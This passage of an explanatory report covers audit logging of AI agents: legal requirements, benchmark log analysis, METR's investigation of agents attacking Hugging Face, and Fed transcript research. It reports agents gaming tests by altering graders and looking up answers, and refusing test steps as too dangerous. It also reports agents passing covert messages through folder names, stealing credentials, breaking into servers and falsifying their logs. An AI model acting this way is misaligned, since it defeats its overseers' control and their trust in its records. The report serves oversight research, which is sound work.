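| 3 | Input | 10:02:00 | The shop's instructions, version 14: refund damaged items only, and get a supervisor's approval above £100 | On what information; under whose authority |
| 4 | Input | 10:02:00 | The tools the agent may use (order search, approval request, card refund) and a limit of 20 steps | Under whose authority |
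| 5 | Input | 10:02:00 | The customer's message: one of her two chairs arrived broken | On what information |
| 6 | Execution | 10:02:04 | The model searches for order 7731 | What happened |
| 7 | Execution | 10:02:05 | Search result: two chairs at £120 each, total £240 | On what information |
| 8 | Execution | 10:02:09 | The model writes that the order is worth £240 and requests approval to refund £240 | What happened |
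| 9 | Execution | 10:14:31 | A named supervisor approves; her screen showed the order number, "damaged on arrival" and £240 | Under whose authority; on what information |
| 10 | Execution | 10:14:33 | The model calls the card refund tool for £240 | What happened |
| 11 | Execution | 10:14:35 | The payment company accepts the refund and returns a reference number | What happened |
| 12 | Output | 10:14:38 | The model tells the customer that £240 is on its way, and the run ends | What happened |
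| 13 | Output | 10:14:40 | A checking program, version 3, compares the refund with the approved amount and passes the run | What happened |

A checker can find the mistake quickly. The search result in entry 7 gave the right price for one chair, so the order system wasn't at fault. The model made the first error in entry 8, where it used the total for the whole order instead. If the log held only the approval and the payment, the checker would see a properly authorised refund and might look no further.

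The log records the supervisor's screen as well as her approval in entry 9, so the checker can see that she could not have spotted the error without looking up the order herself. If the entry held only her name and the word "approved", it would be much less useful, and she would look careless. A log of human approvals should therefore include what each person saw.

Kirgis and colleagues want the grader's input, rules and decision in the log too, because grading is a common source of misleading scores. The shop's checking program compared the refund only with the approved amount, not with the price of a chair, so it would pass any wrong figure that a supervisor had approved.

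How much of the log a checker needs depends on her question. The execution entries alone are enough to count how often the agent searches for orders. To decide whether the agent broke a rule, she needs the rule as it stood that day, and "version 14" helps only if the shop kept that version's text. If the shop never saw the model company's instructions in entry 2, it should log that they are missing, so that nobody later assumes there were none.

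This run was also very simple. In some runs, an agent starts other agents, which work at the same time and take their instructions from it. The log then has to show which agent started which, or a checker can't tell whether the supervisor's approval reached the agent that made the payment.

### Who approved the agent

The log doesn't show why the supervisor's screen left out the item prices, or who decided that this model should handle refunds. People made those decisions weeks or months earlier.

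Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues proposed in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) that companies audit their own AI systems before release and collect documents at every stage of development, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do. In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll argued that to hold a system's owners to account, people need to know how and why the owners built it, as well as how it worked.

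Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, turn these ideas into a list of events to record. They want companies to enter approvals, waivers and the reasons for them in the same tamper-evident record as the technical changes, at the time. For the furniture shop, the entries might include these:

| Date | Decision | Who decided | Reason or condition |
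|---|---|---|---|
| February 3 | Use this model for refunds | Head of customer service | It passed 200 test cases |
| February 10 | Train it further on 5,000 old customer messages | Privacy officer | Staff removed the names first |
| March 1 | Release it to all customers | Head of customer service | A supervisor approves refunds above £100 |
| May 9 | Take item prices off the approval screen without the usual test | Duty engineer, with a waiver from the product manager | The screen loaded slowly; test due by May 16 |

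The last entry shows that the model's mistake only partly explains the refund. The shop had weakened the check that might have caught the mistake and skipped the test that might have revealed that weakness. If the record has no entry for a test by May 16, the checker can also ask the product manager about it.

Ojewale and colleagues use a made-up bank to show how hard this is to work out without such a record. A customer follows a chatbot's advice about a mortgage and later learns that the product doesn't suit her income. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was answering customers that day, what instructions and settings it had, who had approved it, and whether anyone had made an emergency fix. They write that in many organisations this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. They don't measure how many, but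 the problem sounds plausible.

Engineers have good tools for recording code, data and training runs, and Ojewale and colleagues provide free software that adds the decisions. But software can't record an approval that a manager gives over the phone. Decisions are also hard to follow across companies. The shop can record which model it bought, but only the model's developer knows who approved the training data and what worries they set aside. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that companies use shared identifiers so that an investigator can connect the shop's records with the developer's, though the developer would still have to agree to show its records.

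### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and deciding who gets public benefits. Annex I covers products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts, when AI helps keep them safe.

Article 12 mostly sets out what logs are for, not what they must contain. Logs must record events that help people notice when the system may be dangerous or has changed substantially. They must also help the provider (which develops the system or sells it under its own name) and the deployer (which uses it) to monitor the system. Aviation rules, by contrast, list each measurement that a flight data recorder must store.

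The article is more specific about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Their logs must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. A checker could use these logs to investigate a false match, but not to find out how often the system missed somebody, because the provider doesn't have to log the input when a search finds no match.

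Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on deployers. Because the duty is limited to logs "under their control", it could exclude logs that a third company stores, so a deployer should make sure its contract gives it access to them.

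Providers must also write technical documentation before they sell a high-risk system, and keep it up to date (Article 11). The documentation describes the design, the training data and the testing, and includes test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Providers must keep it for ten years after the system goes on the market (Article 18).

Because these periods differ, the documentation can outlast the logs. Suppose a company rejects a job applicant and she learns a year later that it used a faulty AI system. The documentation should still exist, and she may learn a lot from it about how the system was supposed to work, but the log of her application may be gone. She could argue that six months, the act's minimum, was too short for a hiring system, but winning that argument wouldn't recover the log.

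The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force six days before that date and postponed them. The rules now apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from August 2, 2028 for the products in Annex I. The new law also lets small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, use a simplified form for their technical documentation, but it does not change the text of Article 12.

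### What the draft standards would add

Because Article 12 is general, companies will probably rely on technical standards for the details. If a company follows a European standard that the EU has recognised for this purpose, regulators presume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

Two standards on logging are on the way. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) is a draft of the international one, numbered 24970. It sorts the events that should trigger a log entry into three groups:

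- events in operation, such as software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, and users' requests and their outcomes
- warnings from automated monitoring, for instance of bias, of inputs the system wasn't designed for, or of a gradual change in how the model performs
- interventions by the people who oversee the system.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from a German engineering association, adds that log entries about errors should cover their severity, any retries and the steps taken to recover.

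The £240 refund would be a hard case for this approach because nothing crashed, the customer's message was ordinary and no monitor raised an alarm. A shop that logged only the listed triggers would probably keep the customer's request and the payment, but it might not keep the search result that showed the right price. The draft also requires providers to choose which events to log according to risk and to justify their choice in the technical documentation, so a shop that had identified wrong refunds as a risk should log more. But the draft's introduction says developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running.

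That is another reason to keep all of an agent's text at first and cut back later. According to the draft, logging costs money and can slow a system down. These problems matter more for a camera producing constant video than for an agent that handles text, where privacy is a stronger reason to keep less.

The European standard prEN 18229-1, *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account must let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

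Like the experienced-auditor test, this one defines "enough" by what its reader needs to know, but that reader has a narrow question. A log could prove that the employer used the right version of the system for the right purpose without helping the rejected applicant find out whether the system judged her application correctly.

The draft covers events that fail to happen better because it counts an expected change that doesn't occur as an event. A system could therefore log that an approval never arrived. The draft also requires logs to be kept longer if a system could cause irreversible harm. They must be kept until people can identify the harm and attribute it, which could take far longer than six months.

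Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and that the European one had gone out to national standards bodies for comment. The ISO/IEC and CEN/CENELEC listings still showed both as drafts in September. In Europe, prEN 18229-1 is due to be published on May 30, 2027, and ISO/IEC 24970 on June 14. If the committees meet those dates, companies will have about six months to adapt before the first legal deadline.

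### Systems outside the logging rules

Article 12 wouldn't require the furniture shop to keep any log, because handling refunds is not a high-risk use. Most of the jobs companies now give to agents, such as writing code or answering emails, aren't high-risk uses either, although an agent with access to a company's files can do a lot of damage.

An AI system that set Ethel Jacobs's hours of care would be high-risk under the EU's AI Act. But the act isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so it might not have applied to Arkansas's algorithms.

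Systems already on the market before the deadlines are also exempt, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. An employer could therefore buy a hiring system in November 2027 and use it for years without the logging that the act would require if the same system first went on the market a month later. Providers also have a reason to describe their updates as minor. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on August 2, 2030.

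For cars and aircraft, the act leaves requirements such as logging to those industries' own laws. The European Union has also moved machinery into this group. For the other products in Annex I, the European Commission can limit the logging and documentation duties where existing product law gives at least equal protection. It has until August 2, 2027 to specify which ones. The rules for self-driving cars already require a data storage system, so these exceptions needn't mean worse records, but each industry's law needs checking separately.

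The act also excludes AI built solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a product goes on the market. An AI company can run an unreleased agent on its own research for months without Article 12 requiring any logs. The act doesn't cover military or national security systems either.

General-purpose models, including those behind the main chatbots, have separate rules. Developers of the riskiest models must document their attempts to make the model misbehave, and must track, document and report serious incidents, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Investigators could learn a lot from those records, but a developer could produce them all without logging every run.

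The 2026 amendments added one useful power. When a company builds an AI system on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office will in most cases supervise the system, and can order the company to keep any data and documents needed to check that it is following the act. Such an order can stop the company from deleting its logs after six months, but it can't recover logs that the company has already deleted or never made.

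### Frontier developers under US state law

California and New York regulate the developers of the most powerful models, often called frontier models, and mainly require them to publish plans and reports. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and a report on every new frontier model it releases. Each must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or to the appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

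California's law covers some of the internal models that Article 12 doesn't. It requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. It doesn't require logs of what the models do or an outside audit, although developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments. Its clearest rule on keeping records is that a developer that blacks out part of a published document must keep the full text for five years.

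New York's legislature came closer to requiring a replayable record. As passed in June 2025, the RAISE Act required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to replicate them. After negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, the state rewrote much of the law to resemble California's, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

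Published frameworks let outsiders compare what a developer does with what it promised, and incident reports may alert officials to dangers they would otherwise never hear about. But the developer writes those reports itself, after the fact. Suppose a developer reports that an unreleased agent got out of its test environment and that staff stopped it within an hour. Officials would need the agent log to confirm how long it took and to see what the agent did before it was stopped. California could fix this cheaply by requiring developers to preserve the logs of any run involved in an incident as soon as they discover the incident.

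## Reading the logs of AI agents

Researchers have mostly read AI agents' logs in tests, where the logs have repeatedly shown that a score was too high, was too low or didn't reflect a serious mistake. In the summer of 2026, three investigators used similar methods for the much harder task of reconstructing how hundreds of agents had attacked Hugging Face.

### Looked-up answers and faulty scoring

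In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine language models on nine tests of coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 and produced logs containing 2.5 billion tokens. They then used language models to search some of the logs for shortcuts, violated instructions and failed tool calls.

In one of the tests, AssistantBench, agents research questions on the web. In eight cases an agent found the official answer in a copy of the test on Hugging Face or in a scientific paper. Someone who saw only the score would have mistaken these cases for successful research.

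Kirgis and colleagues gathered more examples from other evaluators. In a hacking test called Cybench, agents found web pages that gave the strings they were supposed to obtain by solving the challenge. An agent that had to reproduce a figure from a scientific paper read text files instead of running the paper's code. Other agents altered the grading code so it would report success whatever they did.

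Errors also made agents look worse than they were. On HCAST, a set of software tasks, a scoring bug understated the performance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published results, the grader accepted too narrow a range of numbers and understated the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%. Developers have a much stronger commercial reason to look for bugs that lower their own models' scores than for bugs that raise them. If only developers read the logs, published scores will probably be too high.

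Very different failures can also get the same score. An agent that gives up on a task gets zero, and so does one that leaks the user's credit card details while attempting it. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that used the wrong credit card to book flights.

Their most expensive discovery concerned TAU-bench, a customer-service test. They had used a scaffold from the test's official repository that showed the model some worked examples before it began. After paying for the runs, they found in the logs that some of those examples were tasks from the test itself, so they threw out the results. Anyone could have spotted the leak by comparing the scaffold's examples with the test, but these researchers noticed it only because they had kept the logs and searched them. They couldn't have detected it from the scores alone, because a model that has seen the answers scores higher, as a more capable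 model would.

### The airline test

Kirgis and colleagues studied the airline version of TAU-bench more closely. In each of its 50 tasks, one language model plays a customer, and the agent has to help without breaking the airline's written policy. The agent can look up and change bookings. The researchers compared 13 models using pass^5, which estimates how often an agent would succeed at the same task five times in a row. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task would score only about 33%, because 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

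They began with tasks that agents almost never passed and tasks on which stronger models did relatively worse. A task that is hard but fair should usually favour stronger models, so these results suggested that something was wrong with the test. For each failure, they gave two language models the instructions, the log, the agent's answer and the official solution, and asked whether the agent deserved to fail. Then they checked every task by hand.

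They judged 25 of the 50 tasks to be flawed. In nine, the official solution conflicted with the airline's policy, for instance by cancelling a booking that didn't qualify for cancellation, so an agent that followed the policy would fail. Another eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and the other eight had errors in the database or the grading.

When the researchers excluded the flawed tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Removing any tasks that agents usually fail would raise the average, so the rise alone doesn't prove that the tasks were flawed. The specific fault the researchers listed for each task is better evidence. A team at Amazon had also checked the test and flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were on Kirgis and colleagues' list. The two teams disagreed about nine of the 50 tasks, so the 40.0% figure isn't settled.

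The logs also showed how agents behaved under pressure. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the policy, perhaps to get a refund or an upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their pass^5 scores were similar. The ratio is rough because there were so few tasks, but the difference would matter to an airline choosing between the two.

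Kirgis and colleagues argue that writing better tests is not enough, because nobody can foresee every shortcut a capable agent will find. The airline test supports them only partly. Some of its faults were ordinary mistakes, such as a date of birth that differed between the database and the official solution, and the test's designers could have caught these by working through their own tasks. How an agent succeeds matters in a test because the test is supposed to predict what will happen on other jobs, where the answers won't be on the web. If the agent is doing a real job, it is reasonable to count any success achieved within the rules.

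### Building an automated reader

In a guide from the UK AI Security Institute and several other organisations, Dubois and colleagues explain how to search logs systematically with a program they call a scanner. A scanner can be a simple keyword search or a language model with written instructions.

Log analysis starts with a question. In the guide's main example, the researchers ran agents ten times on each of Cybench's 40 hacking tasks, for 400 runs in all. The scores were lower than expected, so they asked whether the test had worked properly. They put the logs into a common format and removed incomplete runs. Removing them makes sense when measuring ability, but an accident investigator should keep them, because whatever cut them short may be what she is looking for.

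Next, people read some of the logs themselves. The guide recommends choosing some at random and others because they look odd, such as runs that barely failed, hit a limit or succeeded in suspiciously few steps. The researchers found that some agents had refused to do key steps, calling them too dangerous, or had stopped halfway. They could then ask more precisely how often agents failed because they refused.

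They first searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but this missed many refusals because models phrase them in different ways. So they asked a language model to sort each log into one of four categories:

- the agent made an earnest attempt
- it showed some reluctance but made real progress
- it avoided the task without openly refusing
- it persistently refused and never tried.

A language model that reads logs needs very explicit instructions. In early trials, the model sometimes continued the hacking task recorded in the log instead of classifying the log. The guide suggests marking where the log begins and ends, defining every category with examples, and splitting long logs, because models tend to overlook things in the middle of a long text. It also suggests requiring the model to cite the passage that supports each finding, because models sometimes report things that aren't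 in the log.

### Measuring the reader's errors

The researchers then have to compare the reader's labels with people's. They can measure precision, the share of the reader's flags that are right, and recall, the share of real cases that it flags. The table below gives an example from the airline test, with Kirgis and colleagues' own list of 25 flawed tasks treated as correct.

| Who checked | Tasks flagged | Of those, on the list of 25 | Precision | Recall |
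|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon team | 24 | 20 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 73% | 96% |

Both models found nearly all the flawed tasks. But if the researchers had accepted GPT-5's list, they would have thrown out 12 tasks that they considered sound. The models' recall may also look better than it was, because the researchers made their own list after the models had produced a first one, and people are less likely to notice a flaw that neither model flagged.

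Whether missed cases or false alarms matter more depends on the question. Suppose 10 logs out of 10,000 show an agent deleting a database. A reader catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, which is about 100 logs. Only about 8% of its flags are right, but a person can check all 109 flagged logs and discard the false alarms. The missed deletion is a bigger problem because it is among nearly 9,900 unflagged logs, and checking a random 100 of those would have only about a 1% chance of finding it. A reader that looks for rare and dangerous acts should therefore flag anything doubtful.

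When the aim is to count something, both errors matter, but researchers can partly correct for them:

estimated number of real cases = number flagged × precision ÷ recall

If a reader flags 60 refusals with a precision of 75% and a recall of 90%, about 45 of the flags are correct, and those 45 are about 90% of the real refusals. The best estimate of the real total is therefore 50. This works only if the reader is about as accurate on the new logs as it was on the ones people labelled.

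Dubois and colleagues report that their refusal reader chose the right category, out of four, for 99.0% of 400 samples. However, a single researcher supplied the human labels, and refusals are fairly easy to recognise. The guide also names GPT-5 as the reader but gives the accuracy figure for Claude Sonnet 4. This is confusing because the guide tells researchers to repeat the whole check whenever they change the model.

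After seeing the results, the researchers widened one category to include agents that gave up and claimed the task was impossible, then compared the reader with their labels again. Kirgis and colleagues recommend doing the final check on logs that nobody has used to improve the reader. Otherwise researchers can keep adjusting the definitions to fit one set of logs, and the reader may do worse on the next set.

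Kapoor and colleagues checked a sample of the logs that their reader had flagged. This check measures the reader's precision but not how many shortcuts it missed, so the eight looked-up answers they found are best treated as a minimum.

### Reconstructing the attack on Hugging Face

In those studies, the researchers knew what they were looking for, and each log covered a separate run. Neither was true of the attack described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a non-profit that tests AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16.

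On July 7 and 8, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking test. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string. By mistake, perhaps 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed that other agents were using the same store of software packages. They found they could create folders in it and use the folder names as messages. About 1,200 agents communicated this way, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

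OpenAI gave the investigators a copy of the board, which held over 70,000 messages and files. It also gave them about 1,300 agent logs, including the chain of thought. The agents signed their messages with names they had made up, such as PHASEONE10841. To find out which agent wrote a message, the investigators searched the logs for the action that created it. They also looked for the agents that had read it.

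They could then follow a discovery from one agent to the next. On July 9, PHASEONE10841 asked on the board whether anyone had login credentials for Hugging Face. The next day an agent called 38148c found two working sets on the internet and posted them. Early on July 11, the same agent uploaded a malicious dataset that exposed files on a Hugging Face server. Another agent repeated the attack and posted instructions, and hundreds joined in. By that afternoon an agent called JAN183411 could run its own programs on Hugging Face's servers.

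The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how their test would be scored and were less interested in stealing answers. An automated reader examined 100 agents that had joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 were interested in the scorer. But it also found that 89 wanted solutions or other agents' logs, and the investigators didn't have time to check its work carefully. The conclusion also depends on the chain of thought showing the agents' real reasons, which it may not do.

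The investigators corrected a mistake once they had more logs. For their first two visits, OpenAI supplied only about 285 logs, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators saw the word PHASEONE all over the board and took it for a stage in some large project. Before the third visit, METR pointed out the limits of choosing logs this way, and OpenAI then supplied 1,196 logs from a search for agents that had used the board. The investigators now realised that PHASEONE was a name, usually that of one agent that gave hundreds of others their assignments. Someone who read only the smaller collection would have had little reason to doubt the first interpretation.

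### Estimating what was missing

The investigators tested how complete their logs were by comparing them with the board. They took 100 random messages sent between July 7 and July 13, excluding files, and searched the logs for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Many logs had pieces missing, so they estimated that they could see a bit over 90% of the activity.

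A sample of 100 gives only a rough answer. If the investigators had found the source of 92 messages, for example, the true share could plausibly have been from about 85% to 96%. The method also can't measure activity that left no trace on the board. OpenAI had selected most of the logs by searching for the board's address, so the collection may lack agents that took part in the attack without using the board. Some agents exchanged files through outside services, although the investigators think this was a small part of the total.

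Most of the logs were incomplete, partly because the agents' virtual machines sometimes reset and wiped their recent history. The logs also gave no times for individual actions, only approximate times for the start and end of each run. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the rest in the time available. The investigators estimated the times themselves and tested their method on 20 actions for which OpenAI had retrieved exact times. The estimates probably show which day something happened, but may not show which of two agents acted first.

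The investigators also could not explain one important event from the logs. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 that an automated reader had identified as the main coordinators. The investigators think some outside process shut the agents down, but don't know what it was.

They also couldn't test their explanations by re-running the agents, because about 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. That was a sensible precaution with a model that had just helped attack another company, but it meant that nobody could change one instruction and see whether the agents still joined the attack.

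### Who controlled the recorder

About 7% of the logs contained entries that the agents themselves had falsified. Hashes wouldn't have prevented this.

Developers should therefore run the recorder on a machine that the agents can't reach, and test whether agents can interfere with anything that feeds it. The copy of the message board had a similar weakness, because OpenAI made it on July 20, after agents had gained administrator powers over the system that held the board. The investigators think agents are unlikely to have changed much of the content, but they couldn't rule that out.

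The same rule should apply to OpenAI, because its conduct was also in question. The company made the logs, searched them and decided which ones matched. It told the investigators that it had removed nothing from the logs, and they saw no sign that it had, but they couldn't search its systems themselves. If an outside witness had held a count of the runs and a hash of each log, the investigators could have checked that claim without relying on OpenAI's word.

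### The terms OpenAI set

A critic could reasonably object to the limits on the investigation. OpenAI restricted it to the period from June 26 to July 13. By its own account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they continued to break into OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The agreed questions also did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate or how the behaviour had arisen in training. The resulting account therefore describes what the agents did in detail but includes little about what the company could have done to stop them.

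OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed only 30 of the private version's more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought, so the investigators paraphrased the rest. It also cut some background on how the main model was trained and used, which might have helped explain the agents' behaviour.

METR's independence is another concern. It took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of the computing credit OpenAI gave it. It also needs companies to keep inviting it in, and it admits that worrying about discouraging them affected its judgement when it drafted and edited the report.

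METR replies that it still stands by its conclusions. It says that OpenAI removed nothing else relevant to them, except where the report notes it. It also points out that OpenAI twice invited the investigators back after they reported gaps in the data, and answered their questions openly. The credit is less worrying than a fee would be, because METR used it to analyse the logs.

The admission about drafting is more troubling, because readers can't tell which passages it affected. Company auditors also depend on their clients, but a regulator inspects their working papers, and no regulator routinely does this for an investigation like METR's. Still, without METR's account, readers would probably have had only OpenAI's own report. The outside account is much better than that, and METR disclosed the terms, so readers can judge how far to trust it.

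The investigators could read the logs only during short visits to OpenAI, so when they found a doubtful detail while writing, they often couldn't go back and check it. For example, they say that 38148c was probably following another agent's orders when it looked for the credentials, but they had left the building before they could confirm this.

### 130,000 hours of reading

METR says that the logs were often many millions of tokens long. Suppose they averaged 2 million, that a token is about three-quarters of a word, and that a person reads 250 words a minute. Then

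1,300 logs × 2,000,000 tokens = 2.6 billion tokens

2.6 billion × 0.75 = 1.95 billion words

1.95 billion ÷ 250 = 7.8 million minutes, or 130,000 hours

One person working 2,000 hours a year would need 65 years to read the whole collection. If the three investigators had read for ten hours a day, they would have finished fewer than two logs in their six days. By the last visit, OpenAI was letting them process 400 million tokens a minute with a language model, enough to go through all of it in under seven minutes.

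The investigators therefore left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to read and often failed to highlight the most important findings. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of logs.

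The automated readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one log, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The first reader didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second reader to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

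GPT-5.6 Sol was also under investigation, since about 5% of the agents involved were copies of it. The investigators found no case in which it had lied to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed.

Kirgis and colleagues are more optimistic about automated readers. They argue that a model can be an unreliable agent and still a good reader, because looking for one kind of behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. The refusal reader supports this. But METR's readers had a more open-ended job, in which they had to decide what was important, connect events across many logs and summarise them. They were acting as agents themselves, so it isn't surprising that they made the same kinds of mistakes as the agents.

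Some of METR's findings are therefore easier to trust than others. The investigators could count messages and trace them to their writers with fairly simple searches. Hugging Face also reports shutting the agents out on July 13, which matches the logs. The claims about why agents joined and how well they worked together depend much more on the readers' judgement. These claims may still be right, but a reader that sympathises with the agents could describe them as better organised or better intentioned than they were.

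Dubois and colleagues recommend giving the same logs to several different models and having people examine the cases where the models disagree. For an incident like this one, at least one of the models should come from another developer. OpenAI would then have to let a competitor's model read its logs, or let the investigators run an open-weight model on OpenAI's premises.

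## How being recorded changes what is recorded

Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified their own logs. People can also distort a record without altering it, by choosing their words differently when they know outsiders will read them. Researchers can rarely measure this because they would need an accurate record of what people say when they think nobody is keeping one, but the US Federal Reserve made such a record by accident.

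### The Federal Reserve's forgotten transcripts

The Federal Reserve's Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, has 19 members and meets eight times a year. From the 1970s, the staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. The staff did record over old tapes, but only after transcribing nearly every word, and they kept a copy of the transcripts in the archives.

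On a conference call on October 15, 1993, most members of the Federal Reserve's policy committee learned that transcripts of their past meetings had been kept. Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open at the time. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, told a congressional committee that year that publicity could turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The Fed soon agreed to publish the existing transcripts five years after each meeting, and members could expect the same for new ones. Researchers can therefore compare what the same people said before and after they learned that the public would read it.

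*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) used 72 meetings from 1989 to 1997 to test whether publicity discourages disagreement. Members nearly always voted with Greenspan, so the official votes showed little of their disagreement. Meade instead read the transcripts and noted who had argued for a higher or lower interest rate than Greenspan proposed. Members voiced less disagreement after 1993.

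Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, found a similar fall when looking at a longer period, 1970 to 2008. Before the change, 29% of governors' recommendations differed from the chairman's by at least a quarter of a percentage point. Afterwards, the share was about ten percentage points lower, adjusting for economic conditions. It fell much less among the regional presidents.

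But a before-and-after comparison may not separate the effect of publicity from the effects of other changes. The economy was fairly calm in the later 1990s, so members may have had less to disagree about. Gardner and Woolley (2017), in *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*, studied transcripts from 1978 to 2007 and concluded that the chairman's leadership affected members' deliberations more than transparency did.

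### More preparation, less argument

A committee member who expects outsiders to judge her words has a reason to prepare better, but also a reason not to stand out. Publicity could therefore make a discussion both better informed and less frank. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017) tried to measure the two effects separately in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*.

They compared the four years before the change with the four years after it for the 19 people who were members at the time. They counted each member's words, statements, questions and numbers. They also used a program that groups words into topics, such as inflation or financial markets, based on which words tend to occur together.

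After 1993 the average member spoke 30% more words in the debate on interest rates but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. This looks like a move from conversation to prepared speeches. However, the Fed's staff also began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which might have removed some short interjections and so contributed to the drop.

To get around this, Hansen and colleagues compared members with different amounts of experience at the Fed. A newcomer has a reputation to make, while outsiders already know what to think of a veteran, so publicity should affect the newcomer more. In simplified form, they estimated

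extra effect on newcomers = change among newcomers − change among veterans

A recession or a new editing policy should affect both groups about equally, so it drops out of the subtraction.

They also split each meeting into two parts. In the first, members present views on the economy that they have spent weeks preparing. In the second, Greenspan says what he wants to do about interest rates and the others respond. Extra preparation should show up mostly in the first part, and reluctance to disagree mostly in the second, when members have a proposal to disagree with.

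The table shows how much more newcomers changed than colleagues with 20 more years at the Fed, as a percentage of the average before 1993.

| Measure | Views on the economy | Debate on interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers mentioned | +48% | +78% |
| Statements made | no clear difference | −34% |
| Questions asked | no clear difference | −52% |
| Similarity of topics to the committee's average | −7% | +5.5% |
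| Estimated chance of not dissenting | not measured | +3.5% |

In the first part newcomers brought more figures and raised topics that others didn't. In the second they asked far fewer questions, kept closer to everyone else's topics and were a little less likely to dissent. Both effects seem real, but some of the evidence is weaker than it appears in the table.

As a check, Hansen and colleagues reran the analysis on the years before 1993 as if the change had happened in October 1990. They found almost no statistically significant effects, which is reassuring. But the estimate for numbers mentioned in the first part was about as large as the real one, though less certain, so the 48% is weak evidence on its own. The evidence on dissent is also indirect, because it comes from a formula that predicts dissent from the topics a member talks about. When Hansen and colleagues instead used Meade's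 readings of who had disagreed, the difference between newcomers and veterans was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

To judge whether better preparation outweighed the loss of frankness, Hansen and colleagues measured how far other members later took up each member's topics, much as a search engine ranks a page by the links to it. After 1993, newcomers' influence on the committee's debate at the next meeting rose by 1% to 6% more than veterans' did, depending on how the researchers measured similarity, and their influence on Greenspan rose by 2% to 12% more. The researchers conclude that the benefit of preparation was greater. This is plausible, but members could take up a newcomer's topics without making better decisions because of them.

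Iaryczower and colleagues tried to estimate the quality of the decisions directly. They built a mathematical model of how members weigh their information, preferences and reputations, and fitted it to 5,570 recommendations. In their estimates, publicity led to more correct recommendations overall, with an increase in recessions and a decrease in booms. Members hid their usual leanings towards high or low rates in order to seem competent and unbiased, and the benefit of this outweighed the harm from conformity. On this account, some of the disagreement that disappeared had not been useful. The result depends heavily on the model, which the researchers also used to infer which recommendations were correct.

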